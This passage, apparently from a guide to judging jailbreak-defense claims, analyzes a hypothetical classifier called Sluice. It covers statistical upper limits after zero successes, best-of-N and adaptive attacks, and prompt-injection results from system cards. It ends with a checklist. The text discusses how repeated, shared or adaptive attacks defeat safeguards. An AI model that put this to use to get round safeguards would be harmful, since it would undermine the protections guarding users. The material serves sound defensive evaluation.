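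The company also sent the same 300 messages to the model with Sluice turned off, and 60 of them worked. The other 240 failed even without Sluice, so they are weak evidence of how well it works. The paper reports a 2% false refusal rate, but only for everyday questions.

### The limit for zero successes

A success rate of zero in a test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. The usual 95% error bar for a measured rate *p* in *n* attempts is

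*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which has no width at all when *p* is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out this flaw and recommend other intervals for small tests.

An exact limit is easy to derive. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, present it for small medical trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

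*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 300 attempts this gives 0.99%. Dividing 3 by *n* is a good shortcut for more than about 30 attempts. (This limit is one-sided. A two-sided interval, like the one used earlier for the twelve defenses, would end at 1.2%.)

The formula assumes independent attempts, but the 300 attempts on Sluice reuse the same 100 requests and three methods. Bowyer and colleagues warn that ignoring such grouping understates the uncertainty. The limit depends on what the reader wants to generalize to.

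| What one counts | Number, all without a success | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 300 | 1.0% |
| Harmful requests | 100 | 3.0% |
| Attacks that worked without Sluice | 60 | 4.9% |
| Jailbreak methods | 3 | 63% |

The last row matters most to someone worried about new attacks. Even if the three methods were a random sample of all methods, the test could not rule out that more than half of the others would beat Sluice.

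A defense that fails on at most 1% of attempts can also still have real weaknesses. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 13 models. At that rate, there is a 22% chance that 300 independent attempts would all fail.

### Success over repeated attempts

If the true rate were 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts on one request would be

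1 − 0.99^300 = 95%.

This is the earlier calculation in reverse. The figure is pessimistic because 1% is the highest success rate reasonably compatible with the test. One method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. Under that assumption, after 300 failed attempts, there is about a 50% chance that another 300 of the same kind would include a success.

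Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that the formula works well for any single request but not for the average over many. For example, if half of all requests never work and the other half work 2% of the time, the average is 1% per attempt. After 300 attempts on each request, an attacker would have succeeded on about 50% of the requests, whereas applying the formula to the 1% average gives 95%.

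The table shows the same effect in prompt-injection tests. The results for Claude Opus 5, with extended thinking and no added safeguards, come from its system card, a safety report that Anthropic published with the model in July 2026. The results for an older model come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
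|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 per scenario | 27 of 40 scenarios | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 per scenario | 9 of 14 scenarios | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. The average of 0.54% therefore doesn't describe any of the scenarios, and an attacker who can choose the target would choose the weak one.

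Predictions can also be too low. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured how often each of 159 harmful requests worked in 100 tries, then used the formula to predict how many would work at least once in 1,000 tries. The predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average, because the formula gives a request that failed 100 times no chance of ever working. Fitting a curve to the spread of success rates across requests reduced the average error to 1.7 points. This wouldn't help with Sluice, since a curve fitted only to zeros also predicts zero.

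It would be more useful to know how close each attack came to working. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each prompt's probability of producing harmful output, even for prompts whose sampled answers were all safe. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time. The makers of Sluice could publish the classifier's score for each of the 300 messages. If many of the 260 blocked messages barely reached the blocking threshold, slightly different wording might get them through.

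### What the attacker knew and could spend

All of these calculations assume that later attempts resemble the ones in the test. An adaptive attacker breaks that assumption by learning from each failure. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure raises that chance by a twentieth, first to 0.105%. The attacker would have a 93% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, compared with about 10% without learning. The rate of learning is invented, but the example shows why the 1% limit for Sluice doesn't apply to someone who studies the defense.

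Attackers can also share and reuse what works. In the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), about 3.4% of 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules succeeded. When the organizers tested a subset of the attacks, the success rate within ten queries was close to 100% for most models. Dziemian and colleagues also report that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. They call those results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because real attackers usually know less than the entrants did. That claim is too strong, since more skilled entrants might have found more attacks.

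Large numbers of failed attempts don't remove this problem. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. If those attempts had been independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.05% per attempt, but Willison warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach could still get through.

A test described as adaptive needs the same scrutiny. Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5 used an automated attacker that had been trained on the test's 40 scenarios, but against earlier models. The result measures how well that attacker's methods transfer to Opus 5. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might do better.

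Attack success rates at several budgets can be hard to find. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in June 2026 and found that only Anthropic reported how prompt injection success rose with repeated attempts.

### Outside tests

Suppose a university group later sends 200 other published jailbreaks to Sluice, scores the responses itself and finds no successes. The test is independent and adds methods the company hadn't tried. But the group didn't revise any attack after seeing it fail, so the test is still static and therefore weak.

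Even detailed company reports on outside tests need careful reading. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that a contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. The testers also failed to get a complete working cyberattack from Fable 5.1 alone.

The word "alone" is important because in four sessions they did get one by combining Fable 5.1's answers with help from a weaker model. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed the individual requests. It also argued that the weaker model supplied the critical steps. That may be right, but in an independent re-evaluation someone other than Anthropic would decide.

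### How a base rate enters

Before looking at any re-test of Sluice, a reader can start with how often similar claims are sound, meaning that the defense stays nearly perfect against well-resourced attackers who adapt. The earlier estimate that 70% to 90% of such claims would fail suggests a starting probability of about 20% that Sluice's claim is sound. This probability already accounts for the company's 300 failed attacks, since every near-perfect claim comes with a similar result, so raising it because of those attacks would count the same evidence twice.

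In a hypothetical set of 1,000 defenses like Sluice, 200 are sound. If 95% of the sound defenses pass a re-test and the rest fail because of judging or setup errors, 190 of them pass. If the re-test is weak and half of the 800 unsound defenses also pass, 590 defenses pass in total, of which 32% are sound. If the re-test is strong and only a tenth of the unsound defenses pass, the total is 270, of which 70% are sound.

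In general, if *h* is the starting chance of soundness, and *a* and *b* are the shares of sound and unsound defenses that pass, the chance that a defense is sound after passing is

*ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*).

The table keeps *a* at 95% and varies the other two inputs.

| Starting chance | Half of unsound defenses pass | A tenth pass | One in fifty passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 51% | 84% |
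| 20% | 32% | 70% | 92% |
| 30% | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| 50% | 66% | 90% | 98% |

The result depends less on *a*. If errors in a strong re-test meant that only 70% of sound defenses passed, a defense that passed would have a 64% chance of being sound, down from 70%. Failing a re-test is much more informative than passing one. With the original inputs, a defense that fails even the weak re-test has only about a 2% chance of being sound.

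Passing two weak re-tests would raise the chance from 20% to 47%, but only if the tests were independent. If both tests used the same list of jailbreaks, the second would add almost no evidence.

The hardest input to estimate is *b*. A tester can estimate it by running the same attacks on defenses already known to fail and counting how many of those defenses pass. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than a tenth of unsound defenses would pass, the tester would have to break 29 out of 29 known failures. Few testers could do this, so the numbers in the table are more useful for comparing re-tests than as precise probabilities.

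### Verdict and checklist

The narrow claim about Sluice has held so far. The three methods did not get past it, people checked the responses, and the university group got the same result with other published jailbreaks. The broader claim that Sluice stops jailbreaks remains untested, and the inputs above give it roughly a one in three chance of being sound. A company could reasonably use Sluice to block jailbreaks that people copy from the internet, but it would need other protection against attackers who keep trying.

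The same steps work for other claims:

- Restate the claim with its threat model, including the number of tries.
- Name the assumption the defense relies on, and look for an attack that tests it.
- Read the responses, or at least a sample of those the judge marked as failed attacks.
- Compare the results with the same attacks on the undefended model, and find the false refusal rate.
- Replace a zero with an upper limit, counting requests and methods as well as attempts.
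- Check whether the attackers knew the defense and could revise their attacks.
- Find out who designed and scored any outside test, and whether the same attacks have broken other defenses.
- State the conditions in the verdict.

For Sluice, a sentence reporting the company's result could read:

> Three published jailbreak methods produced no harmful answers from a model protected by Sluice in 300 single-message attempts, with each method tried once on each of 100 harmful requests. The same model without Sluice gave 60 harmful answers. The 95% upper limits on the success rate against Sluice are 1% of attempts and 3% of requests. Sluice also blocked 2% of everyday harmless questions. The methods were not adapted to Sluice, and nobody has yet reported a test using attacks that were.
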